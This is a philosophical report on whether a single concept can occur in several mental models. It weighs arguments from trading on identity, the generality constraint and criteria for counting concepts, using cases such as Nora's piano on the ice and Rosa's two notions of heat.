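3. Reaching a conclusion in this way is legitimate only if the same concept occurs in each model.
4. Many of the conclusions that people reach in this way are legitimate.
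5. So the same concept often occurs in several models.

Nora has never moved anything over a frozen pond, and she also applies what she knows about ownership to library books and what she knows about melting to butter. So it would be a weak objection to the first premise to say that she has a single large model of moving heavy things over frozen ponds. Merging her models only because she uses them together would make residentialism trivially true.

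Children combine knowledge from different subjects in the same way. Shea describes work by Bascandziev and Carey on six-year-olds, many of whom say that a single grain of rice weighs nothing, as children in Carey's earlier studies said of a crumb of polystyrene. They change their minds when they see one grain topple a see-saw made of card, and just as often when they only imagine it. What they know about balancing gives them a reason to revise what they say about weight, and they don't need to be told that both involve the same quantity.

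The third premise needs the most support, and the philosopher John Campbell provides some with his notion of trading on identity. Compare two inferences:

- The piano weighs 250 kilograms. The piano is Marta's. So something of Marta's weighs 250 kilograms.
- The morning star has no moons. The evening star has clouds. So something with no moons has clouds.

The first inference is fine as it stands. The second has a true conclusion, but an astronomer who didn't know that the morning star is the evening star wouldn't be entitled to draw it without adding that as a premise. In the first, Nora simply relies on having thought about the same thing twice, which Campbell calls trading on identity. He holds that thinkers are entitled to do this when they think of the thing in the same way both times or, in this report's terms, with the same concept.

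At some point Nora has to rely on her two thoughts being about the same piano without a premise stating that they are. Suppose she did need such a premise, one so obvious that she doesn't notice it: the piano in her first thought is the piano in her second. That premise mentions a piano twice, so she would have to make sure that its first piano is the heavy one and that its second is Marta's. She would then have two gaps to close instead of one, and closing each with another premise would leave four, then eight.

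This is a good argument that all thinkers trade on identity somewhere, but it doesn't show that they do so across models. A residentialist can say that Nora trades on identity within each model and uses a premise, or something else, to move between models.

Nora's inference counts against residentialism even if it does not trade on PIANO. Because the inference concerns one particular piano, she may have a single concept of that individual, THAT THING, which she uses in all three models, and apply three different concepts of pianos in general to it. THAT THING would then occur in three models, and a single exception is enough to refute residentialism. Nora can also reason in the same way with no individual in mind. From the beliefs that pianos are heavy and that pianos are expensive, she can infer that some heavy things are expensive, and here she trades on PIANO itself.

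### Recombination

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that thoughts must satisfy a general requirement that concepts recombine, which he called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F, and has a concept of being G, must be able to think that a is G.

Nora can think that the piano is heavy and that it is borrowed. HEAVY presumably belongs with weight and support, and BORROWED with ownership. If PIANO existed only inside the model of weight, it couldn't combine with BORROWED. A residentialist could supply a second PIANO for the ownership model, but the thought that the piano is too heavy to be worth borrowing requires HEAVY and BORROWED in the same model, so one of them would need a duplicate too. The constraint applies to every pairing, so each new pairing could require another duplicate. A mind with 10,000 concepts and 100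 models could end up with a million representations, one for each concept in each model. Every model could then represent everything, and it would be hard to say what made one of them a model of ownership in particular.

A residentialist's better answer is that a concept can get its identity from one model and still be used in thoughts outside it. A chess player can think that the bishop is under the sofa without having a chess-based model of sofas. The generality constraint rules out concepts that can be used only within their own models, but it doesn't specify what makes a concept the one it is.

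Shea makes this answer harder to maintain. He observes that when people combine concepts in a new way, they can usually also imagine what the new thought describes. His example is a regiment of soldiers mounted on polar bears. Few readers will have thought of this before, but most can picture it at once, including what is likely to happen to the soldiers. They work out the consequences from what they know about riding, cavalry and large carnivores, which takes more than placing SOLDIER next to POLAR BEAR. If Nora does the same with THE PIANO IS BORROWED, then she is using PIANO outside the model of weight, in the model of ownership, which the home-model view allows and residentialism doesn't. Shea claims only that concepts combine freely "to a first approximation", and he accepts that people sometimes fail to imagine anything that matches the thought, but the argument requires only that they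 often succeed.

### Two models of inflation

Another argument starts from disagreement. Priya forecasts inflation from the money supply. If money changes hands at a steady rate, inflation is roughly

π = m − y,

where m is the growth of the money supply and y is the growth of output. With money growing at 6% and output at 2%, she expects inflation of 4%. Tom forecasts it from the labour market, using

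π = πᵉ + b(u* − u),

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u is unemployment, u* is the rate of unemployment at which inflation holds steady, and b is a positive number. People expect 2% and unemployment is at its steady rate, so Tom forecasts 2%.

Priya and Tom disagree, and they could bet on the outcome. Their disagreement, like Ann and Ben's over bishops, would be hard to explain if each person's concept were defined by their own model.

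The same reply works here, because Priya and Tom both refer to the rise in prices that the statistics office will publish. Shea doesn't claim more than this. On his account, two labels in one person's mind belong to the same concept if they connect to the same store of information, but two people have separate stores. Their concepts can share a referent, and he sees no stronger sense in which they must be the same. So the argument counts against the view that a model determines what INFLATION refers to. It is only a weak objection to a residentialist who thinks the world determines that, as Weiskopf does with his referential content.

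The argument is stronger when applied to one person. Many economists know both equations. An economist who gets 4% inflation from the first and 2% from the second will think that something has gone wrong, and will look for a mistake or settle on a figure in between. She wouldn't do this if the two results were about inflation-as-money and inflation-as-jobs and she saw no connection between them. Like the beliefs that light is a wave and that it isn't, the results conflict for her only if the same concept occurs in both, or if something else connects two different concepts.

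### Links instead of a shared concept

The residentialist can take up this last possibility and argue that links between model-bound concepts do everything that a shared concept would do.

*Mental Spaces*, by the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, published in English in 1985, offers a precedent. Mental spaces are small, partial models that people set up as they talk, of a story, a painting or someone's beliefs, for example. Connectors link an element of one space to its counterpart in another. This explains how a speaker can sensibly say, "In the painting, the girl with blue eyes has green eyes." The hearer uses the blue eyes to identify the real girl, follows a connector to the painted girl, and assigns the green eyes to her. Representing the girls as two elements avoids giving a single element eyes of two colours, and the connector still records whom the painting depicts.

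Fauconnier's spaces are temporary, and he wasn't defending residentialism, but a residentialist can apply the idea to lasting models. Nora would then have three concepts joined by connectors, PIANO-AS-LOAD, PIANO-IN-THE-SUN and PIANO-AS-PROPERTY, each of which is the concept it is because of its role in one model. When she works out that the load will go through the ice, a connector takes her to the conclusion that Marta's property will go through the ice. The connector is a standing feature of how her mind gets from one thought to another, not a premise, so it doesn't start a regress. As long as it joins concepts of the same thing, it will lead her from truths to truths. The third premise of the main argument would then be false, because a reliable link would make the conclusion legitimate without a shared concept.

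Links can also deal with the economist, whose two concepts of inflation meet through a connector. They even have an advantage in explaining lapses. Someone who knows perfectly well that batteries must stay out of the kitchen bin may still drop the dead one from the lamp into it. If the person has two battery concepts and a weak link, this isn't surprising. (With one concept, we have to say that the right information was in the store and failed to come to mind, which is hardly a strange thing to say about memory either.)

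How good the reply is depends on what a link is. Some connectors join things that nobody takes to be the same. When a librarian says that Plato is on the top shelf, the hearer goes from the philosopher to his books, but if the books were printed in Oxford, the hearer won't conclude that the philosopher was. Nora's connectors have to let her apply to one concept whatever she finds out with the other, so something in her mind must make them work as identity links.

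One candidate is a belief that the load is the property. Nora could form such a belief, and the astronomer who learned about Venus acquired one. But the belief would be an extra premise, and to connect each concept directly with every other, a thinker with n models of pianos would need n(n − 1)/2 of them, which is 3 for three models and 45 for ten. A central representation with a link to each model would need fewer connections, only ten for ten models. If that representation can also combine with others to form thoughts, it is what Shea calls a concept.

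The other candidate is a mechanism that works without any belief. The trouble is that such a mechanism wouldn't justify the beliefs it produces. Imagine an ancient astronomer whose brain happened to turn every discovery about the morning star into a belief about the evening star. His new beliefs would be true, but he couldn't say why he held them. If we ask Nora why Marta's property would end up in the pond, however, she will say that the piano is too heavy, and this is a complete answer. The residentialist can reply that Nora's link is so smooth that she never notices going from one concept to another. But if the link passes on everything immediately and without further thought, it is hard to see what her three concepts do that one wouldn't.

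For Shea, information about pianos can belong to one concept even if it is spread through memory, provided that reaching one part of it gives the thinker access to the rest. No single index has to hold the information together. Three model-bound concepts with perfect links would count as one concept by this standard. A residentialist may object that the standard is too generous. Modern astronomers pass easily between what they know about the morning star and what they know about the evening star, but it isn't obvious that the two concepts became one when astronomers discovered that both are Venus. Shea accepts that a person can have two concepts of one thing, but if the difference between having one concept and having two lies in how readily information in one place gives access to information in another, it will sometimes be a matter of degree.

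A link is therefore a real alternative to a shared concept only if it can be missing or incomplete, so that someone could have both concepts without connecting them. Nothing in Nora's case suggests a link of this kind. Such a link is more plausible for batteries or the two masses in physics, but the main argument can't settle those cases without evidence of how people reason. When people move freely between models, the difference between perfect links and a shared concept is mostly one of wording.

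### Stores for building models

Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, partly supports both sides. He proposes that representing a category means having a store of knowledge that one can use to build models in different contexts. Nora's knowledge of pianos would include what they look like, what makes them sound and how to move one round a corner. She would use it today to build a model of a piano on ice, and tomorrow to build one of a party with music. This proposal is close to Shea's picture of one store that serves many models, and it supports the view that several models can share a concept.

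But Pesonen also treats the whole model as the basic unit of representation, and says that its components have no interpretation in isolation. He illustrates the general idea with a salt shaker, a pepper mill and a mug that someone puts on a table to show the positions of three Lithuanian cities. The pepper mill stands for Kaunas only as part of this arrangement. If the parts of mental models are like this, whatever stands for the piano in Nora's model of the ice gets its identity from that model, as a residentialist would say. Pesonen also finds it plausible that people form models first and categories later, to keep track of what recurs across situations.

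These claims are compatible if the first is about the store and the second is about the parts that people build from it, but that leaves open which of them is the concept. The pepper mill example is little help here, because whoever put the mill on the table could already think about Kaunas. Pesonen recognises that minds can't simply decide what their models stand for, as diners and scientists can, and he describes a process of selection instead. On his account, the brain retrieves a model that fits the situation and uses it for as long as its predictions hold up. When they don't, the brain switches to another model or builds a new one out of old material.

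Suppose Nora had set out across the pond after all and heard a crack. She would quickly replace the model in which the ice holds with another, but she would go on thinking about the piano throughout. Something has to survive the replacement, and on Pesonen's account the obvious candidate is the store. If concepts are what people carry from thought to thought, his proposal leans towards the view that models share them.

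It leans only slightly, because many of his models are temporary, and a residentialist already accepts that a concept from one lasting model can appear in many temporary ones. Pesonen's stores count against residentialism only if a single store serves lasting models of different subjects, such as weight and ownership. He says that people can transfer knowledge flexibly through networks of models, which suggests that one store can serve several subjects, but he doesn't argue that linked stores, one for each subject, would work less well.

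## How to tell one shared concept from several linked ones

If information passes freely between two mental models, it is hard to tell whether they share one concept or contain separate concepts that are well linked. To decide, we need a criterion for when two tokens belong to the same concept. There are several such criteria, and they give different results even in ordinary cases.

Ancient astronomers called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus. Frege used this example to show that an identity statement can be informative. Someone who knows that Hesperus is Hesperus may still be surprised to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

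The other case is Rosa, who cooks in a restaurant and takes an evening class in physics. At work, heat is low, medium or high, and a good pan holds it for a long time. In class, heat is energy that passes from a hotter thing to a cooler one, and Rosa calculates it in joules as

Q = mcΔT,

where m is the mass of whatever is warming up, ΔT is its rise in temperature, and c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree. Bringing a litre of water from 20°C to the boil takes about 1 × 4,200 × 80, or 336,000 joules. Does Rosa have one concept HEAT, or two?

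### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is that two tokens belong to the same concept if they stand for the same thing. HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS both stand for Venus, so this criterion makes them one concept, and then we can't say what astronomers failed to realise when they took Hesperus and Phosphorus for two different bodies. Concepts that stand for nothing are a problem too. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that fuels were supposed to release, and warmth by caloric, a weightless fluid that was supposed to flow from hot things to cold ones. Neither exists, so we can't use what they stand for to distinguish PHLOGISTON from CALORIC, though they were plainly different concepts.

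We can't apply the criterion to Rosa until we know what her kitchen concept of heat stands for. "Medium heat" on the hob is the rate at which the burner gives out energy. The heat of an oven is its temperature. The heat that gets into a joint of beef is roughly what her physics teacher means by "heat".

A second criterion, inferential role, assigns two tokens to the same concept if they support the same inferences. It correctly separates HESPERUS from PHOSPHORUS, because the astronomers could infer that dawn was near from seeing Phosphorus but not from seeing Hesperus. It also implies that Rosa has two concepts of heat. In the kitchen she infers that a pan just off the stove still has plenty of heat in it, but in class she would lose a mark for writing this, because physicists don't describe heat as something a body contains.

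The criterion can also count too few concepts. Weiskopf's *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* discusses an example of Fodor's in which someone tells you only that Jackson was a painter and that Pollock was a painter. Your two new concepts seem to support the same inferences, but you can sensibly wonder whether Jackson was Pollock.

In other cases it may count too many concepts. Weiskopf imagines Ada, who knows only that cancer is the disease her uncle had, and Beth, who knows only that smokers often get it. Most of us would say that both have the concept CANCER. Atomists conclude that no information about cancer is part of the concept, since someone could lack any given piece and still have the concept. Weiskopf replies that this shows only that no particular piece is necessary, not that a person could have the concept without having any others.

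A third criterion uses mental files, which are stores of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. In *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*, Marchi and Newen (2024) give the example of a three-year-old, Anna, and her red puppet, Nina. Anna's file on Nina contains how the puppet looks and feels to hold, the joy of playing with it, and the fact that it was a present from grandma.

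Weiskopf uses files to answer Fodor. When you hear the names "Jackson" and "Pollock", you open two files. They stay separate even while their contents match, because files are distinguished by their location in memory. If you discover that Jackson was Pollock, you can merge them. On this criterion, the astronomers had two concepts because they had two files. How many files Rosa has depends on how she understood her first lesson. She probably has one if she thought her teacher was telling her more about the thing she cooks with, but she has two if she thought "heat" was a technical term that happened to be spelled like a kitchen word.

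Marchi and Newen would say that one file can serve more than one concept. They argue that a person can use the same information about water in two ways. On an imaginary planet, the lakes are filled with a clear, tasteless liquid whose chemical composition differs from that of our water. This liquid is water if surface properties are decisive, but not if it has to be the same substance that fills our own lakes. They count these two uses as different concepts because the mind handles the information differently in each. Rosa might likewise use one file about heat according to two sets of rules.

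The fourth criterion is the physical vehicle, the brain state that carries a representation as ink carries a printed word. Counting concepts by their vehicles is difficult even if concepts are mental representations, the view that the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls the default position in cognitive science. Khalidi points out that what happens in the brain when someone uses a concept is a different question from what makes it that concept. People also seldom use only one concept at a time, so it is hard to isolate the activity that belongs to each.

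Even with a perfect brain scanner, we would have to decide which similarities between brain events matter. Weiskopf mentions a dilemma raised by the philosopher Murat Aydede. If physical make-up determines whether two mental symbols have the same form, creatures with different enough brains can't share any symbols. If a symbol's relations to other symbols determine its form, holism returns, now about symbols rather than their meanings.

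| Criterion | HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS, before the discovery | Rosa's HEAT | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reference | One concept | One or two, depending on what the kitchen concept stands for | Sharing |
| Same inferential role | Two | Two | Residentialism |
| Same mental file | Two | One if she added the lessons to her old file, two if she opened a new one | Sharing |
| Same physical vehicle | Unknown | Unknown | Neither, so far |

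Identifying concepts by what they refer to favours a shared concept, because models of different subjects are often about the same things. For example, a person's models of circuits and recycling can both refer to the battery in a lamp, which must stay out of the kitchen bin. Treating concepts as mental files also favours sharing, because a file can hold anything a person takes to be about one thing, whichever model it comes from.

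Inferential role favours residentialism only if we consider each model separately. If we combine everything Rosa can infer about heat, at work and in class, we get a single concept with a long and slightly inconsistent role. So the residentialist again needs an independent way to tell the models apart. Adopting one of these criteria without argument therefore already settles much of the dispute.

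### Two tests of what a person can do

It may be better to ask what someone with one shared concept could do that someone with two linked ones couldn't. One test is whether information learned through one model becomes available in the other without a further inference that both are about the same thing.

Suppose Rosa learns on Tuesday that boiling water stays at about 100°C however much heat it receives, because the extra energy turns water into steam. On Wednesday her orders are late, and she has to decide whether to turn up the burner under potatoes that are already boiling hard. To see that this would be pointless, she has to realise that the potatoes will cook no faster unless the water gets hotter. But if she has one concept of heat, she doesn't also have to work out that the heat from the burner is the heat from Tuesday's lesson.

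The shared-concept view predicts that she can use the lesson at the stove as soon as she has learned it, provided that it comes to mind. If she has two concepts, she can use it there only if the two are linked. The link may be weak, or it may work in only one direction, so that physics improves her cooking but nothing she notices while cooking helps her with physics. A residentialist should expect at least some patchy transfer of this kind.

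Rosa might turn up the burner for other reasons, such as forgetting the lesson or following a ten-year habit. Reminding her of what she learned about boiling is a good way to find out. If she immediately turns the burner down, she had only failed to remember. If she can recite the lesson but sees no connection with her potatoes until someone tells her that the lesson was about the same heat, she probably has two concepts. Correctly applying the lesson to her potatoes is harder to interpret, because she could also do that with two perfectly linked concepts.

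Machery (2009), in his précis of *Doing without Concepts*, proposes a similar test, on which two pieces of information about something belong to different concepts if retrieving and using one doesn't make it easier to retrieve the other. The test is sensibly limited to a sufficient condition for having two concepts, because thinking of salt makes it easier to think of pepper even though they are different concepts.

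The other test is whether the person can coherently wonder if the two are the same. The astronomers could wonder whether Hesperus was Phosphorus, and someone eventually discovered that it was. On the shared-concept view, the person should have nothing to wonder about when one concept occurs in both models. If each model has its own concept, the question should always make sense, even when the answer seems obvious.

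Nora, who thought of a piano both as a load and as her neighbour's property, could wonder whether two particular pianos were the same one. It is hard to see what it would mean for her to wonder whether pianos, considered as heavy things, are the same kind of thing as pianos, considered as possessions. The same is true of many other ordinary concepts. This favours one shared concept over several linked ones, although a strong enough link might also settle the question before Nora could ask it.

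The test can also create the second concept it is meant to detect. If someone asks Rosa whether the heat in her kitchen is the heat in her textbook, she may open a second file just to consider the question. Weiskopf notes that you could hear about a painter called Jackson on two occasions and wonder whether Jackson was Jackson. Someone who has met identical twins only one at a time and takes them for one person can't wonder whether they are the same, because she has one file for both, much as the Florentine experimenters seem to have had one concept for heat and temperature.

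The tests can disagree. Someone who drops a dead battery into the kitchen bin may fail to use what they know about recycling, yet the question of whether the batteries in lamps are the batteries that need recycling may make no sense to them. On Machery's test, this person might have two battery concepts, but on the second test they seem to have one. The second test seems the better guide to how many recombinable representations a person has, because Machery's also depends on memory and habit. Machery's test is more useful for predicting what the person will put in the bin.

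In another test, Machery assigns two bodies of information to different concepts if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person treats both judgments as equally authoritative. Most people associate grandmothers with grey hair, but when they meet a young-looking one, they let the fact that she is the mother of a parent override this association, so both pieces of information can belong to one concept. By this test, Rosa counts as having one concept if she regards "there's heat in the pan" as a loose way of speaking that physics corrects, and two if she thinks it is strictly true at work and strictly false in class.

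### Many concepts of one thing

Some researchers, including the pluralist Weiskopf, think it is a mistake to expect a single concept for each category. People usually identify birds by their similarity to typical birds or to birds they remember. But Weiskopf cites work by Lance Rips in which people accepted that a bird could look, eat and reproduce like a large insect, as long as it had something important in common with birds, such as bird parents. Weiskopf concludes that a person has a family of bird concepts rather than one for all purposes.

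The members of a family differ in the kind of information they contain rather than in subject, so Rosa's mental model of the kitchen could include both a prototype of a hot pan and a causal understanding of hot pans. Pluralism about kinds of concept is therefore no evidence for residentialism.

The main reply to pluralism is that something has to link the concepts in each family. A person who switches from one way of thinking about birds to another still takes both to be about birds. Weiskopf accepts this in a comment on his blog post *Keeping concepts in context*, where he says that some kind of mental file system is needed to mark concepts that track the same thing. An atomist like Fodor could call whatever does this marking the concept BIRD, and describe the rest of the family as information about birds. Weiskopf would probably object to the label, but both would agree that one mental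 item for birds persists across these uses.

Machery draws a more radical conclusion. He defines a concept as a body of knowledge about something that people retrieve by default when they categorise, reason and so on. He argues that people have at least three concepts for most categories. A prototype records what members are typically like, a set of exemplars records particular members, and a theory records causes and functions. He thinks these have so little in common that psychologists would do better to drop the word "concept" and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

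Part of Machery's evidence comes from a study he did with Selja Seppälä, which used pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit." Between 20% and 80% of participants accepted both sentences, depending on the pair. Machery suggests that people use a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other, but he grants that there are other explanations. "In a sense" prompts people to look for a sense in which each sentence is true, and "fruit" has a botanical sense and a culinary one, so the participants may have had two concepts of fruit and only one of tomatoes.

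Weiskopf objects that psychologists need a general word for what prototypes, exemplars and theories do in thought. The visual system may also use prototypes to recognise objects, so the word "prototype" alone doesn't distinguish thinking about a dog from seeing one. Other animals might think with structures that humans don't have, and without a word like "concept" it would be hard to say what those structures have in common with ours.

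Machery's proposal also has little effect on the dispute about sharing. He wants psychologists to stop using "concept" for bodies of knowledge, but he says philosophers use it for whatever enables people to have beliefs and desires about something. Rosa would still need something that lets her think about heat, and we could still ask whether she uses the same thing in both places.

### Concepts with and without language

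Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, also argue that concepts divide into different kinds, but they think the most interesting division is between representations that involve language and those that don't. Piccinini's reason, given in *The Argument for Concept Splitting from Language*, is that creatures that can master a language are much smarter than those that can't, and a radically different kind of concept might explain why.

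In *Two Kinds of Concept*, Piccinini distinguishes implicit concepts from explicit ones. Implicit concepts are similar to prototypes, perhaps with some causal information added. Explicit concepts also contain whatever the language faculty needs to process them, and people use them to think about unobservable and abstract things. A person can have both kinds for one category. Piccinini thinks that people start with an implicit concept of intentional action, which they use to interpret each other, and acquire an explicit one later.

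Rosa might then have an implicit concept of heat from years of burned fingers and an explicit one that she can define. But this would divide her concepts by way of thinking, and she could use both in the kitchen, where she reacts to a hot handle and also reads recipes.

In the comments on Piccinini's post, the philosopher Martin Roth asks what gives explicit concepts their greater power to represent things. Piccinini answers that language connects them to other explicit concepts, and so to a whole culture. Roth describes an opposing view, which he finds in Paul Churchland's work. Even if people need language to acquire the concept ATOM, it may still be the same kind of representation as BIRD. Whether thinking with language takes two kinds of representation or one kind with more connections is an empirical question, and Piccinini and Scott say their original arguments are empirical too.

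### A new concept every time

The psychologists Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan (2011) reject stable concepts altogether. In *Ad hoc cognition*, they suggest that people construct every concept afresh each time they use it, so that "no idea is ever the same twice". The term "ad hoc" comes from Barsalou, who used it for categories that people make up to suit a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. In *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) explain how Casasanto and Lupyan's claim applies to familiar categories. On their account, someone thinking about pets constructs a different concept of a bird than when thinking about flying animals or food.

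On this view, Rosa has made thousands of concepts of heat, not just one or two. The concept she used for Monday's soup was distinct from the one she used for Tuesday's, just as it was distinct from the one in her physics homework.

Machery uses evidence for default knowledge against similar claims by Barsalou, and that evidence also counts against this view. In one of Barsalou's own experiments, people confirmed that skunks smell about as quickly after reading that a skunk was under a willow as after reading that one had stunk up the neighbourhood. The smell came to mind whether or not it was relevant. But people were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on after a sentence about renovating it than after one about a roof creaking under a repairman. So context apparently changes some of what people retrieve, but not all of it. Barsalou also found that when people rated how typical things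 were of a category on two occasions, their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.8 or higher, which would be surprising if they had started from nothing each time.

Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, offers a compromise by distinguishing two stages in a concept's life, storage and use. The stored concept is stable enough for people to add to what they know, while the concept they form on a given occasion depends on the context. This resembles the distinction between types and tokens. Tokens of HEAT can vary and still belong to one type because they come from the same stored concept.

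Rosa's concept of heat also has to be stable enough for her to trade on identity, which means relying on it being the same concept in two thoughts. She does this when she thinks that the pan is hot and that hot things burn, and concludes that the pan will burn her. Casasanto and Lupyan could say that she draws on the same experience in both thoughts. But that leaves the original question of whether she draws on one body of experience in the kitchen and in class.

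### Shared words

The linguist Vyvyan Evans offers another way to reconcile one concept with many models. In *What's in a Concept?*, he distinguishes concepts in the linguistic system from concepts in an older conceptual system, which he thinks many other species have in some form. Linguistic concepts are schematic, while those in the conceptual system are rich and resemble the experiences they come from. For example, someone's concept of a cat in the conceptual system includes something of what it is like to stroke one and hear it purr.

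He calls his account the theory of lexical concepts and cognitive models. A lexical concept is the schematic content that goes with a word. A cognitive model is a body of richer, non-linguistic knowledge, and the lexical concept gives a speaker access to it. On this theory, the word "heat" would come with one lexical concept that can lead Rosa to different models. "Turn down the heat" would take her to what she knows about burners and sauces, and "calculate the heat" to what she knows about joules.

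Evans mentions patients with apraxia who can no longer use a hammer but can still name one and describe it in detail. He takes this as evidence against the most radical embodied theories, on which concepts consist entirely of brain states like those involved in perceiving and acting. The evidence also suggests that a person can lose one kind of knowledge about hammers and keep access to others. If the concept HAMMER belonged to the knowledge of how to use a hammer, as a home-model view might hold, these patients should have lost the concept entirely.

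Locating the shared concept in language could explain how a speaker gets from one word to several models, but a shared word isn't enough for a shared concept. "Heat" can also mean a preliminary race, and nobody wants to credit Rosa with a single concept that covers both these races and the heat of her oven. We would still need the four criteria to decide when two uses of a word express one lexical concept.

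People can use the same concept in different situations without having a word for it. Most people know the plastic tip on the end of a shoelace but don't know that it is called an aglet. They might notice that it makes the lace easier to thread, and later use one to press the reset button on a router. Both uses seem to draw on the same understanding of the tip as a small, stiff object.

Bilingual people can have several words for what may be a single concept. Suppose Rosa grew up speaking German, calls heat "Hitze" in the kitchen and "Wärme" when she talks about radiators, and learned physics in English. If she applies a physics lesson about heat to cooking dumplings without having to work out that both involve the same thing, then what she carries from one mental model to the other can't be the content of any single word.

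## Concepts that seem to have no model

Residentialism also fails if even one concept belongs to no mental model. Philosophers and psychologists have described many candidates, mostly in debates about other questions. A candidate may lack a model's structure (related parts that stand for different things), its predictions, or both. Some of the best-known candidates, however, have both the structure and the predictions.

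### Elms and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, says he can't tell an elm from a beech. He knows only that both are common deciduous trees. Yet his word "elm" stands for elms, and he is mistaken if he calls a beech an elm.

Putnam explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Plenty of people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. Everyone else can talk about gold without being able to recognise it, as long as they can consult the testers. Putnam compares such a word to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, rather than to a hammer.

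He also says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. This is true if "concept" means the information he has. But he has two recombinable representations, because he can think that a disease is killing the elms and sparing the beeches, and can sensibly wonder whether elms are a kind of beech.

ELM does have a place in a model, Putnam's general understanding of trees, which lets him predict that an elm will be bare in January and will fall over if its trunk is sawn through. But he would predict the same things about a beech. This is still a problem for a residentialist, because ELM and BEECH are different concepts with the same role in the same model.

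Putnam also imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. His double there is identical to him, molecule for molecule, so the two men have the same mental models. But when the double says "elm", he means beech. So nothing in either man's head, including any model, determines which tree his word stands for.

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who is much better informed. He has had arthritis for years, knows it stiffens the joints, and correctly thinks it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

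Burge then changes only the patient's community. The man's body, experiences and habits of speech stay the same, but doctors and dictionaries now use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has no thoughts about arthritis and instead has a different concept, which covers the wider range.

The patient's model of arthritis has both structure and predictions, since he can expect stiff fingers and plan his day around them, so ARTHRITIS is not a model-free concept. Burge's argument is about whether the patient's model determines which concept he has. The model is the same in both communities, so if the concepts differ, something else must distinguish them.

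Putnam allows that two people whose words stand for different things can be exact duplicates in their thoughts, so a residentialist might say that the community determines what "elm" refers to while a private model determines the concept. Burge argues against this in *Other Bodies*. When Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, his double, on a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid, is not hoping for water, so their thoughts differ as well as their words. This conclusion has a lot of support, but even a residentialist who rejects it has to explain how one man can have separate concepts of elm and beech, as in Putnam's example, when his model doesn't distinguish them.

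### NOT and OR

Rosa, the cook with the physics class, comes home to a dark flat. She thinks either a fuse has blown or her flatmate Ivan hasn't paid the electricity bill. Then she finds the receipt for the bill and concludes a fuse has blown. The first possibility comes from her model of circuits and the second from her model of the household's money. It is unclear which of the two models OR belongs to. If Rosa had a separate OR for each, neither could join a thought about fuses to a thought about bills.

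OR does have a structure around it, consisting of rules like the one Rosa used: from A OR B and NOT B, infer A. *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* notes that even atomists tend to explain logical concepts by their inferential role, though they refuse to explain most other concepts that way. This helps residentialism less than it may seem to, because OR has no subject matter. Its rules are the same whatever A and B are about, so OR by itself gives Rosa no predictions about fuses or bills.

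Psychologists who explain reasoning by temporary models have had to find a place for such concepts. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, holds that people reason by envisaging the possibilities that are consistent with what they start from. If both things might have gone wrong, Rosa starts with three:

- The fuse has blown and Ivan has paid.
- The fuse is intact and Ivan hasn't paid.
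- The fuse has blown and Ivan hasn't paid.

The receipt eliminates the last two models. OR doesn't appear in any of these models, but it determines how many Rosa has to consider. *New paper on compound negation in Acta Psychologica* (Khemlani, 2014) explains that the theory predicts "A and B", which leaves one possibility, should be easier to understand than "A or B", which leaves more than one. Denials should show the opposite pattern, since denying "A or B" leaves one possibility while denying "A and B" leaves three.

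NOT is harder to keep out of the models. Johnson-Laird thinks that mental models are iconic as far as possible, meaning that their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as a map's does. But he admits that nothing iconic can represent negation. A picture of a bare table doesn't single out the lamp's absence, because it shows the absence of a radio equally well. A picture of the lamp on the floor shows where the lamp is, but the viewer has to infer that it isn't on the table.

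His solution is to add a symbol to the model, written ¬ in *Negating compound sentences* (Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird, 2012). If F stands for "the fuse has blown" and U for "the bill is unpaid", denying "F and U" yields the models F ¬U, ¬F U and ¬F ¬U.

The mark ¬ represents negation only because the thinker treats a model containing ¬F as excluding F. People apply this skill to models of any subject, so NOT can occur in all of them without depending on any one of them for its identity. If a residentialist proposed that NOT comes from a lasting model of logic, that model would have to cover every subject, and Rosa would still have to use NOT in her models of circuits and money, so the concept would occur in more models than residentialism allows.

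### Counting without numbers

Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten in order without knowing what most of them mean, much as they might recite "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Susan Carey calls this kind of memorised list a placeholder structure, because the words hold places for meanings that children supply later.

The evidence comes mostly from the Give-N task, which the psychologist Karen Wynn used in influential studies in the early 1990s. An experimenter puts out a pile of small toys and asks the child to give a puppet a certain number of them, starting with one. If the child gives the right number, the next request is one higher, and if not, one lower. To count as knowing "two", a child typically has to give two toys on at least two of three requests for two, and must not usually give two when asked for another number.

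Children pass through the stages in the same order, though the ages vary a good deal.

| Stage | What the child does | Rough age |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-knower | Gives any number of toys, whatever the request | 2 |
| One-knower | Gives one for "one" and a handful for anything else | 2 to 2½ |
| Two-knower | Gets "one" and "two" right | 2½ to 3 |
| Three-knower or four-knower | Gets numbers up to "three" or "four" right | 3 to 3½ |
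| Cardinal-principle knower | Counts out any number within the list | 3½ to 4 |

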